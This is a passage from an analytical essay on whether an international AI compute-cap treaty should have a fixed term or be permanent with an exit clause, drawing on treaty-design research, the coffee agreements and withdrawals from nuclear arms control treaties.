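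Fearon works through a case in which the difference between the deals is 1, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average delay is then one year, and the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within that year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the average delay is two years and the chance of agreement in the first year is 39 percent. At 2 percent, they are five years and 18 percent. These figures are for the slowest outcome the model allows, since one state may also concede immediately.

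The same reasoning applies when cooperation will be useful only for a limited time. Central banks that want to steady a currency over the next few months gain little by spending those months arguing. In Fearon's model, the shorter the period, the sooner the states agree on average. At a 10 percent discount rate, an advantage worth 1 a year is worth 10 if it lasts forever but about 3.9 if it lasts five years. A five-year compute cap would therefore cut the reward for holding out by about 60 percent compared with a permanent one.

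Under Fearon's time limit, the central banks lose part of their opportunity with each week of argument, but a five-year treaty's term normally begins when the treaty enters into force. Stalling for a year would therefore delay the cap without using up any of the five years. A limited term also reduces the reward for holding out only if the parties expect to reopen the terms afterward. If they expect the first treaty's allowances to become the starting point for the next, they will fight over them almost as hard as over permanent ones.

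Another weakness is that the model allows only two possible deals, so the states cannot compromise between them. Fearon acknowledges that when states know each other's interests and can propose any compromise, they typically agree at once in such models, whatever the discount rate. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then a way to show that it can manage without one. Negotiators could easily compromise on the level of a compute cap, but the United States and China would each have good reason to hide how much they feared losing an AI race.

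Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. In June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished." Fearon concludes that Washington accepted the cost of the arms race because it expected Moscow to give way first. A government ahead in AI could reason the same way. But the Soviet Union's refusal to allow on-site inspections also held back arms control in the 1950s, and serious talks on limiting missiles followed the development of spy satellites. The example shows that rivals may bargain hard when a long future is at stake, but not that a shorter treaty would have brought them to agreement sooner.

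### A short term as insurance

Governments often cannot tell in advance how an agreement will divide its benefits, and they may refuse to sign if they could be stuck with a bad share. In Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states facing this problem can decline to cooperate, sign one permanent agreement, or sign a short agreement and replace it with a permanent one. The short agreement lets them learn who benefits and then renegotiate, so it becomes more attractive as uncertainty about the division of benefits grows. The paper's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

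The more a country's fortunes change for reasons other than the agreement, which is called noise, the less the parties learn from a trial period. A compute cap would involve a lot of noise. If Chinese AI companies fell behind during the first five years, Beijing might blame the cap, but the cause could equally be a shortage of advanced chips or a series of poor investments.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, predicts when states will choose an end date from three variables:

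- **Uncertainty** is high when events outside the parties' control could change who gains from the agreement, or when nobody knows how it will work in practice. High uncertainty favors an end date.
- **Relative risk aversion** is how strongly a government prefers a safe result to a gamble with the same average result. Cautious governments favor an end date.
- **Cost** is the price of having an end date, mainly the time and political effort of negotiating again. A high cost favors a permanent agreement.

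An invented example shows how these variables interact. A government is considering the effects of a compute cap over the next 20 years. After subtracting lost business from the gain in safety, it expects the cap to be worth an average of 5 points a year. The cap is equally likely to suit its companies better than its rival's, and be worth 12 points a year, or to suit them worse, and be worth minus 2. The government will know which after five years.

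Under a permanent cap, the government keeps whatever it gets. Under a five-year cap, the two countries negotiate a fairer cap when the first one expires. The new cap is worth 5 points a year to each country, but negotiating it lowers this government's total by 8 points. The government is cautious, so it values each option at the average result minus 80 percent of the gap between the average and the worst result.

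| Choice | If the cap suits it | If the cap hurts it | Average | Value to the cautious government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | 240 | −40 | 100 | −12 |
| Five-year cap, then renegotiation | 127 | 57 | 92 | 64 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that didn't mind risk would choose the permanent cap, which has the higher average payoff because it avoids a second negotiation. The cautious government would sign the five-year cap, but would rather have no agreement than a permanent cap.

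The choice also depends on the other two variables. If the cap could be worth only 4.5 or 5.5 points a year, even the cautious government would prefer the permanent cap, by 92 points to 90. If renegotiating subtracted more than 72 points, it would refuse both caps.

The example also depends on the second negotiation succeeding. If the government expected the talks to fail and the cap to lapse after five years, it would expect either 60 points or −10. A cautious government would value that gamble at −3, slightly less than no agreement. Insurance against a bad deal is useful to this government only if it expects a better deal to follow. New START's parties never negotiated a successor, so an American or Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a better deal would follow.

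There is some evidence that states do learn and renegotiate. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that governments reopen two-country treaties protecting foreign investors after learning more about their legal and political consequences. They emphasize what governments learn from arbitration. An investor's claim shows a government fairly clearly what its treaty costs, but it is hard to see what would provide similarly clear information about a compute cap.

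Learning can also end an agreement. In Bowen, Lammert and Levkun's *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025), two parties decide whether to join an agreement that favors one of them, but they don't yet know which. Either can leave at any time, which ends the agreement. Each party joins if it is hopeful enough and leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favors the other. Vague terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer. Unlike in Koremenos's model, the parties can't adjust the terms, so the disappointed party leaves.

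Expectations about power can matter as much as uncertainty. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives up a valuable opportunity if it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. It would prefer a short agreement now and a better bargain later. A state that expects to grow weaker has the opposite interest. Tingley finds that a side likely to lose bargaining strength has more reason to let talks break down when it cares more about the future or thinks another round of negotiation is more likely. A five-year AI agreement could therefore reassure a country that expects to catch up but worry one that expects to lose its lead.

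### What the samples of treaties show

Koremenos tested the insurance theory on the Continent of International Law dataset, a random sample of treaties drawn from more than 50,000 agreements registered with the United Nations. One group of trained coders judged what problems the parties were trying to solve, including uncertainty. A separate group recorded what the treaty text provided, including its duration. The separation matters because someone who had just read that a treaty expired after five years might be more inclined to call its subject uncertain. At least two people coded each agreement, and they disagreed on about 4 percent of the questions on average.

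The 2005 test strongly supported the predictions. States used end dates more often when uncertainty and relative risk aversion were higher, and less often when the cost was higher.

The breakdown by subject loosely fits this result. In an early version of the dataset, which had 145 agreements, coders found high uncertainty about future conditions in 80 percent of economic agreements, 68 percent of security agreements, 48 percent of environmental agreements and 43 percent of human rights agreements. Economic agreements also have end dates much more often than environmental ones.

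These agreements show only what states chose once they had decided to cooperate. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2015), Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff tested whether a limited term made agreement quicker, as Fearon's model implies. They also used a random sample of agreements on different subjects, and those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Bearce and colleagues conclude that negotiators can trade durability for speed by including an end date.

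This is the most direct evidence that a limited term makes agreement easier, but the end date may not be the cause, because many short agreements are routine. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes how the United States sold surplus crops to developing countries under agreements that changed every few years. It made four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the products and quantities each time. Officials can copy much of the previous text, and would probably finish quickly even if the agreement had no end date. Officials negotiating a new limit on superintelligence would have no previous text to copy.

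The parties' previous dealings could affect both the term they choose and the speed of the talks. The political scientists Copelovitch and Putnam reanalyzed the evidence on treaty design and added the parties' prior agreements to the explanation. Governments with a long record of cooperation know more about each other, so they may need less protection against surprises. A comparison that ignores this record could mistake an effect of familiarity for an effect of the end date, or miss an effect of the end date that familiarity hides.

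None of these samples includes treaties that governments tried to negotiate but never signed. This is a serious gap, because the question is whether a short term can secure a treaty that would otherwise fail. If insisting on permanence often made negotiations fail, the worst delays would be missing from the data and the advantage of short terms would look too small. It would also look too small if negotiators chose short terms mainly in difficult talks. Routine agreements make it look too large, and nobody can tell from signed treaties alone which bias is larger.

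Fearon gives another reason for caution about signed treaties, which is that governments rarely bargain seriously over limits they think they cannot enforce. The agreements that exist therefore come mostly from areas where enforcement looked manageable. How to verify a compute cap is still unsettled, and a shorter term would not help an inspector find a hidden data center.

Security treaties are also scarce in the data. The early version had only 25, so each one made up 4% of the group. The later dataset has 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 and includes almost all the major arms control treaties. But many of its other security agreements carried out the Mutual Security Act of 1951, an American law on aid to friendly countries. An agreement to send military aid to an ally is a poor guide to how the United States and China would negotiate limits on each other.

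The large share of agreements with end dates in Koremenos's dataset doesn't mean that cooperation usually ends on those dates. Koremenos counts a treaty once however often the parties extend it, but counts a replacement treaty as a new agreement. The friendship treaty between China and Russia would appear once even if it renewed automatically for a century, while four successive short treaties on the same subject would appear as four.

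Withdrawal and escape clauses can also reassure governments that are wary of a permanent treaty. The average agreement in the dataset has a withdrawal clause, which may already make a permanent treaty feel less permanent. It has no escape clause, which would let a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach because governments know that the division of long-term gains can change. A trade escape clause might allow a temporary tariff, which a government can later remove. A temporary exemption from a compute cap would be much riskier, because a model trained during the exemption would still exist after the exemption ended.

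### A chain of coffee agreements

The coffee trade is the clearest example of governments using short treaties to cooperate for decades. Producing and importing countries signed fixed-term agreements in 1962, 1968, 1976 and 1983. Bilder's *The International Coffee Agreement* describes the 1962 agreement as a five-year treaty that replaced a more limited short-term one. The 1962 agreement entered into force provisionally among 37 countries on 1 July 1963.

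The agreement tried to raise and steady the price of coffee by limiting exports. Each exporting country received a quota, and importing countries helped enforce them. The quotas also determined how many votes each exporter had, so a country with a larger quota had more say over later decisions.

Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant position in the coffee market. Many African countries were producing more coffee each year and wanted quotas that could change. Koremenos argues that this dispute would have been intractable without an end date. Brazil could accept the 1962 agreement because it protected Brazil's share for a few years, and the African producers could accept it because they would soon be able to ask for more. The distribution changed with each new agreement, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement.

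*Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) uses the international coffee agreements to show how limited terms can help states cope when their relative power shifts unpredictably. A treaty that divided computing power between countries could face the same dispute over shares, with the United States in Brazil's position and a country quickly building data centers in the position of the African exporters. A single cap on the size of training runs would leave less to divide, though the parties would still have to argue over chip stocks and exemptions.

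The short term probably also helped bring in the United States, which normally favored free markets but feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies and push those countries toward the Soviet bloc. Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would have rejected an indefinite agreement. It could depart from its principles for a few years in response to what it saw as an emergency. A government alarmed about AI might see a temporary cap the same way.

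An end date alone was not enough to win over Congress, however. Krasner (1973), in *Business Government Relations*, concludes that Congress would not have approved the agreement without the support of some large coffee roasting companies, even though it did not benefit the American coffee industry. The successive coffee treaties avoided a permanent commitment but required repeated negotiation and approval. AI companies might be less willing to support a limit on their main product, and each successor treaty would give them another chance to oppose it.

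*Market Power in International Commodity Trade* (2015) estimates that the coffee quota system raised prices 75 percent above the level that competition among exporters would have produced, and transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. But *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli 1995) finds that none of the four agreements stabilized prices for an extended period.

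The quota system lapsed in 1989, and scholars disagree about why. Koremenos compares the lapse to ending a medical treatment because the patient has recovered: prices had risen, Latin American economies had diversified and the United States had won the Cold War. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, instead call it a failure and blame incomplete membership and members' conflicting aims. Koremenos's explanation doesn't fit the timing well, since the Soviet Union survived until 1991. The chain of agreements kept countries cooperating for about 25 years, but it did not protect them once they could not agree on another round of quotas.

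Coffee is also a favorable case. Coggins describes it as the exemplar among five major commodity agreements and says the other four, for cocoa, sugar, natural rubber and tin, had modest success at best. When the coffee quotas ended, exporters lost income but could try to negotiate again, whereas a lapse in an AI agreement might allow a company to train a dangerous system before governments could reconvene.

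### A temporary treaty that everyone expects to last

Governments may accept a short agreement more readily because they expect to renegotiate it. They have less reason to expect this if the agreement is meant to become permanent without a second ratification fight. If a five-year compute cap would continue automatically unless someone objected, a government that looked ahead would know that a poor allowance might last for decades. It would bargain harder at the start, and much of the speed that Fearon's model predicts for short agreements would disappear.

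How much a limited term eases agreement depends on which provisions continue after it ends. A treaty could keep the ban on very large training runs in force by default but require the parties to renegotiate each country's chip allowance every five years. Governments would have less reason to fight over the first allowances. The drafters would still have to decide what happened if the parties could not agree on new ones. If the old allowances stayed in force, the country that benefited from them could refuse every change. If they lapsed, the other country could use the threat of a chip race to demand more.

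The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a formula in advance, such as one that gradually moves allowances toward equality unless they choose something else. But they would then bargain over the formula as they would over a permanent term. Each detail they settled in advance would prevent a later dispute, but it would also give them another reason to hold out for better terms now.

Short terms can also make renegotiation riskier as the end date approaches. Fearon reports that in the Kennedy Round, a set of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before a 1967 deadline, when the American president's negotiating authority was about to expire. Later trade negotiators let similar deadlines pass without a deal. Governments renegotiating an AI agreement would have the same incentive to hold back their best offers until the final weeks, when an election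 or a dispute over another issue could leave them with no agreement.

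## Whether permanent treaties hold when parties can leave

A permanent treaty spares its members the repeated negotiations that kept the coffee agreements going, but its permanence may mean little if any member can leave at a few months' notice. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a random sample of treaties. Only 13 treaties, about 6 percent of the sample, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

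A treaty of unlimited duration normally binds each party only until that party chooses to leave. How long it holds could depend on how difficult the exit clause makes withdrawal, or on how much the parties still want the treaty's benefits.

### The supreme interests clause

The usual withdrawal clause in arms control treaties dates from 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, explain that the Americans needed a right to withdraw to win the Senate's consent, because China might soon test a bomb and seemed unlikely to join.

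The first American and British draft listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party or a test by a state outside the treaty that threatened the leaving state's security. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted general wording that did not hint at China. The three governments agreed that a state could leave if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty," had jeopardized its supreme interests.

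The NPT's drafters borrowed this language and the three months' notice, and made leaving slightly harder by requiring a withdrawing state to notify the UN Security Council and explain its reasons.

Lawyers disagree about who decides whether those events are serious enough. The American legal scholar Abram Chayes wrote in 1972 that the similar clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty leaves every part of the test to the withdrawing party. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, reads arms control treaties the same way. Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, argue that its drafters wanted the Security Council and the other parties to judge the reasons too. During the talks, Egypt said that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power." Brazil objected that the Council should have no part in withdrawals from treaties.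 The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss anything that could affect international peace.

The treaty text supports Chayes, since it lets a party leave "if it decides" that the events meet the test. But the Security Council can act without first finding a withdrawal invalid. The UN Charter lets it respond to any threat to peace, and the notice period gives it three months to do so. Acting requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so this safeguard would do little if the United States or China, which both hold vetoes, left an AI agreement.

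A state that has given notice of withdrawal is still bound until the notice period ends. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, adds that it remains responsible for any violations it committed before leaving. Under an AI agreement that capped training compute, a government could not lawfully start a run above the cap until the notice period ended, but it could build the data center for that run in the meantime unless the agreement also restricted construction.

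### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from treaties with more than two parties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onward, a state left one of these treaties about every ten days. The withdrawals were concentrated in relatively few treaties, however. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost at least one party. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14 percent for those concluded from 1945 to 1949.

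Leaving a treaty is therefore fairly routine, but the totals are weak evidence about arms control. Some states leave only to drop an obsolete agreement or replace it with a newer version. The count also omits treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty, and withdrawal notices that states took back before they took effect.

Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) examined withdrawal clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties. About 60 percent of the treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods were twelve months and six months. According to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the study also found that notice periods tended to be longer where the parties had an incentive to cheat, and that treaties meant to stop governments from going back on their own promises tended to have longer waiting periods before any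 party could leave.

Using data on 86 agreements from the same study, Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice. Koremenos and Nau's results suggest that negotiators would normally choose a longer period for an AI agreement, because a country could gain a lead by secretly exceeding a compute cap. But the NPT requires only three months' notice, which shows that governments sometimes want a quick exit even from a very important security treaty.

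The most relevant exits all come from agreements of unlimited duration:

| Treaty | Who left | Notice required | Exit took effect | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea | 3 months | January 2003, by its own account | American hostility |
| ABM Treaty | United States | 6 months | June 2002 | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile states |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States | 6 months | August 2019 | Russian violation |
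| Treaty on Open Skies | United States, then Russia | 6 months | November 2020 and December 2021 | Russian violations, then the American exit |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Lithuania | 6 months | March 2025 | Threat from Russia |
| Mine Ban Convention | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | 6 months | December 2025 to February 2026 | Threat from Russia |

### North Korea's two announcements

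North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon found evidence that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and they asked to visit other sites. North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing the inspectors' supposed bias and a military exercise by the United States and South Korea. It did not offer to let inspectors in during the notice period.

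Bunn and Timerbaev find both reasons inadequate. Such exercises were common and did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. But China would not support strong action, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors.

Talks with the United States were more effective. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect, and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement. That agreement broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

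On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that all but one day of the required three months' notice had already passed in 1993. This argument is weak, because a state can take back a notice before it takes effect, and North Korea had done so and then stayed in the treaty for almost ten years. Its 2003 complaints also included some that were not in the original notice, such as President George W. Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil." But even a new three-month notice period would have ended in April, and after that the dispute was about whether North Korea's reasons were good enough.

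The dispute over North Korea's withdrawal has never ended. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, and some governments, including that of the United States, consider North Korea to be violating the treaty. The Security Council did not try to block the withdrawal in 2003, when China and Russia wanted negotiations. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and North Korea ignored the Council's demand to reverse the withdrawal.

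The case led the European Union to propose limits on what a departing state could keep. Nuclear materials and facilities developed for peaceful purposes would remain under inspection after a withdrawal. The departing state would also have to freeze equipment acquired from other countries so that it could later be dismantled or returned. This requirement resembles the duty to give up chip clusters in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's AI draft. Governments never adopted the EU proposal. The NPT's members agreed on no substantive conclusions at their 2005 review conference, where the United States called withdrawal a "sovereign right."

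### Three American exits

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, saying the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks." He also argued that relations with Russia had changed since the Cold War. These changes were gradual, and the word "future" suggests that the danger had not yet arrived. Bush could still use the withdrawal clause because it left the decision to his government.

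Two days after the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, the United States broke ground on a site for missile interceptors in Alaska. The withdrawal also ended START II, a treaty to reduce nuclear warheads, because Russia's parliament had approved it on condition that the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev think the looser treaty the two countries signed in 2002 was probably part of what the United States gave Russia in return for leaving.

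The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. From 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of the banned type. In February 2019, the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations at the same time because of the alleged violation.

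The suspension removed most of the protection of a notice period, because the United States no longer considered itself bound while it waited to leave. The United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days after the treaty ended in August. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying such missiles, but said in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by its self-imposed limits.

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. A member could leave without giving a reason, but it had to give six months' notice, and the parties had to hold a conference to discuss the effects. The United States gave notice in May 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. The other parties held the conference in July, but it did not change the American decision. The withdrawal took effect in November, after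 Donald Trump had lost the presidential election but before Joe Biden took office.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty without a Senate vote, as presidents have generally done with treaties in recent decades. Biden's administration decided not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021. Rejoining would probably have required another two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a permanent treaty avoids a second ratification fight only while the country stays in it.

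The Paris Agreement's exit clause had more effect. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but no party could withdraw in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal then required twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023). The exit took effect in November 2020 and lasted only 107 days because Biden rejoined. The three-year bar had expired by the time Trump returned to office in 2025, so the second exit took effect a year later, with most of his term still to come.

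### Landmines and cluster munitions

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led several European countries to leave treaties that Russia had never joined. Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. It gave notice in September 2024 and left the following March. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits antipersonnel landmines. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that they needed every available means of defending their borders.

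The mine convention requires more of a departing state than most treaties do. The state must give "a full explanation" of its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council. If it is at war when the six-month notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. These requirements were little obstacle to five countries at peace, which could easily explain their decision and leave before a war started.

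Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war. In July 2025, it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the convention has no provision for suspension and several other members objected. The wartime rule kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but did not make it comply. An AI agreement that barred withdrawal during a crisis could have the same result.

These exits resemble the case that worries Finke, in which a country outside an AI agreement develops a capability that the members have given up. They also show that a treaty can survive the loss of several parties. About 160 countries remain in the mine convention, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But a compute cap would be much less likely to survive the departure of the United States or China.

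### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iran's parliament has been debating whether to follow North Korea out of the NPT. In September 2026, the lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji Deligani proposed an urgent bill to leave the treaty, arguing that after two rounds of attacks on Iran, membership only harmed the country. John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to fast-track the bill. Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported that the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said later that month that parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal. Iran had still not decided to withdraw in mid-November, when Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that another senior lawmaker had questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

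Iran could make a stronger legal case for withdrawal than North Korea did, because attacks on nuclear facilities are clearly related to the treaty's subject. The European Society of International Law commentary *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* also notes that the benefits of leaving may look compelling.

Yet Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not leave, on the instructions of more senior officials. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), he thought Iran should withdraw only if it already had a nuclear weapon, and he warned that even discussing withdrawal could be damaging.

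His argument implies that notice periods have a weakness. A country that gives notice warns its rivals, while it is still vulnerable, that it may be about to build something dangerous. If it expects them to attack, it has a reason to prepare in secret and give notice last. A country leaving an AI agreement would have the same reason to accumulate chips before giving notice.

Countries can also use withdrawal as leverage, sometimes without actually leaving. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal led to direct talks with the United States. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both. A country that had fallen behind in AI could similarly give notice to demand a larger chip allowance.

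### Treaties nobody has left

No party has left the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 members, even though its exit clause is almost the same as the NPT's. The wording of the clause therefore cannot explain why North Korea left the NPT but stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention.

North Korea also belongs to the biological convention, and the United States accuses it of violating that treaty. Inspections may explain why it has stayed in the convention but announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Under the NPT, inspectors had found evidence against North Korea and wanted to see more, so it had to admit them, refuse openly or leave. The biological convention has no inspectors, so a member can cheat without facing that choice. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years while it was a party, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, later admitted. A treaty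 may keep its members because nobody enforces it, so an AI agreement with good inspections could lose more members than one without them.

The parties' interests explain the survival of the 1963 test ban better than its withdrawal clause does. In October 1964, China tested a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, just the kind of event that American negotiators had wanted to be able to withdraw over. The United States stayed in the treaty because it could still test underground and wanted less radioactive fallout and fewer countries testing weapons.

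Removing the exit clause would not necessarily stop a determined government from leaving. Helfer describes how North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no such clause. The UN Secretary-General and the committee that monitors the treaty both rejected the attempt, and North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee. Membership placed little burden on it, since the committee could not compel it to change its conduct. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause, then returned the next year.

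Exit clauses seem to matter most when a government might change its mind about leaving. The Paris Agreement's waiting period nearly outlasted Trump's first term, and North Korea's notice period in 1993 left time for a deal. The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period made no difference, because the Bush administration still wanted missile defenses at the end of it. Even so, the ABM and INF treaties, both permanent, each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as New START. Two treaties are too few to show that permanence was the reason, but the right to leave did not make them short-lived.

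### Four months or twelve for an AI agreement

Finke's four-month notice period and the twelve-month period in the draft by Scher and colleagues address different dangers. Finke wants members to be free of the cap before an outside country can overtake them. Finke bases the notice period on the four-month construction record, rather than the twelve months planned for the fastest gigawatt-scale data center, on the assumption that members cannot reliably detect or prevent an outsider's buildup. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

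Scher and colleagues worry more about the country that leaves. Their draft requires that country to give up its large chip clusters during the twelve months before the agreement stops binding it.

For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose that a departing country can buy all the chips it wants, and that each Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. The country might match the first phase of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which had about 100,000 H100s, in four months. It might build a gigawatt site, enough to power roughly a million H100s, in twelve months.

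| Terms of departure | Computing power on the day of exit | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Training possible in the first 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months, construction allowed | 100,000 new chips | 7 hours | About 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Twelve months, construction allowed | 1 million new chips | 42 minutes | About 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Twelve months, large clusters removed | A cluster of 16 chips | 5 years | About 1.7 × 10²² FLOP |

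Without limits on construction, the longer notice period would let the country leave with ten times as much new computing power. The other members could build during the same months, so giving notice might start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The United States and China could also start training in their existing data centers the day they left.

If the departing country obeyed the dismantling rule, however, it would need at least another four months of construction to start again. That would give the other members at least 16 months' warning in all, and longer if they controlled the supply of chips. The rule would also have to limit the total number of chips left in small clusters, because a country that kept 100 clusters of 16 chips and connected them efficiently could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days.

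However, a departing government may well not comply during its notice period. North Korea offered no inspections during its notice period, and the United States suspended its INF obligations on the day its notice began. A government leaving an AI agreement could likewise refuse inspections and suspend its obligations. The drafters could at least help the other members detect a refusal early by requiring the departing country to shut down its largest clusters within the first month. If it did not, the other members would have eleven months to respond before it left.

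Strict terms may also lead governments to refuse to join, or to stay and cheat, a risk Helfer identifies for exit clauses in general. One compromise would tie the notice period to the reason for leaving. A member could leave after four months if the agreement's inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to catching up. Otherwise, it would have to wait twelve months and remove its large clusters before leaving. The inspectors would be making a judgment that arms control treaties have usually left to the departing state, and the United States and China might not accept that.

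Negotiators could also copy the Paris Agreement's waiting period. If a compute cap took effect in January 2029, a three-year bar on giving notice followed by twelve months' notice would keep every member in until January 2033. That is four years, the length of an American presidential term. The next president could give notice on the first day in office.

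## What states lose once a treaty is permanent

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not want to leave it in 1995, but they wanted the five nuclear powers to disarm, and they could press for this by withholding their support for extending the treaty. Once they had made the treaty permanent, they had nothing comparable left to bargain with.

### The case for a renewal date

The nuclear powers valued the NPT because it kept other countries from building nuclear weapons. A vote every 25 years on whether to extend it would give them a reason to keep their promise to negotiate on disarmament, since members who saw no progress might let the treaty end. According to the Acronym Institute, many countries without nuclear weapons considered the five-yearly reviews and a periodic extension decision their only leverage.

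Malaysia and Nigeria defended this view just after the conference made the treaty permanent, in speeches recorded in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Malaysia said that indefinite extension gave the nuclear powers "a carte blanche." It argued that rolling 25-year periods would have kept the treaty in force just as long and given members a legal basis for judging whether the nuclear powers had complied. Nigeria objected to permanence without a timetable for disarmament. It predicted that the nuclear powers would feel less urgency to negotiate and that countries outside the treaty might be less likely to join.

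Supporters of permanence also saw the decision as a chance to bargain. Tariq Rauf worked on the extension for Canada. In the interview by Onderco and Rauf, he recalls that Canadian officials in 1994 thought the decision offered "unique leverage" to win concessions on disarmament.

The end of the conference suggests that this leverage disappeared quickly. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) reports that the nuclear powers had rejected any disarmament timetable as unrealistic. Once they had secured the treaty's permanent extension on 11 May, Britain and France in particular seemed unwilling to compromise on the disarmament section of a final declaration. The talks collapsed the next day.

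### The case for permanence

A treaty that might end protects its members less, even while it is in force. A government that doubts whether its neighbor will still be bound in ten years has a reason to prepare for the worst, which gives the neighbor a reason to do the same. An expert quoted in *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, calls a fixed-term extension a "death sentence" for the treaty.

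That criticism is strongest against a single fixed period and weaker against the automatic renewals that Malaysia wanted. But a renewal date gives members leverage only if the nuclear powers believe the members might vote to end the treaty, and the members would then also have to live with doubt about whether it will survive.

The Soviet Union had stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus. In a summary record from the United Nations (1995), the Belarusian delegate asks the conference to imagine the Soviet breakup without the NPT and warns that similar situations could arise again.

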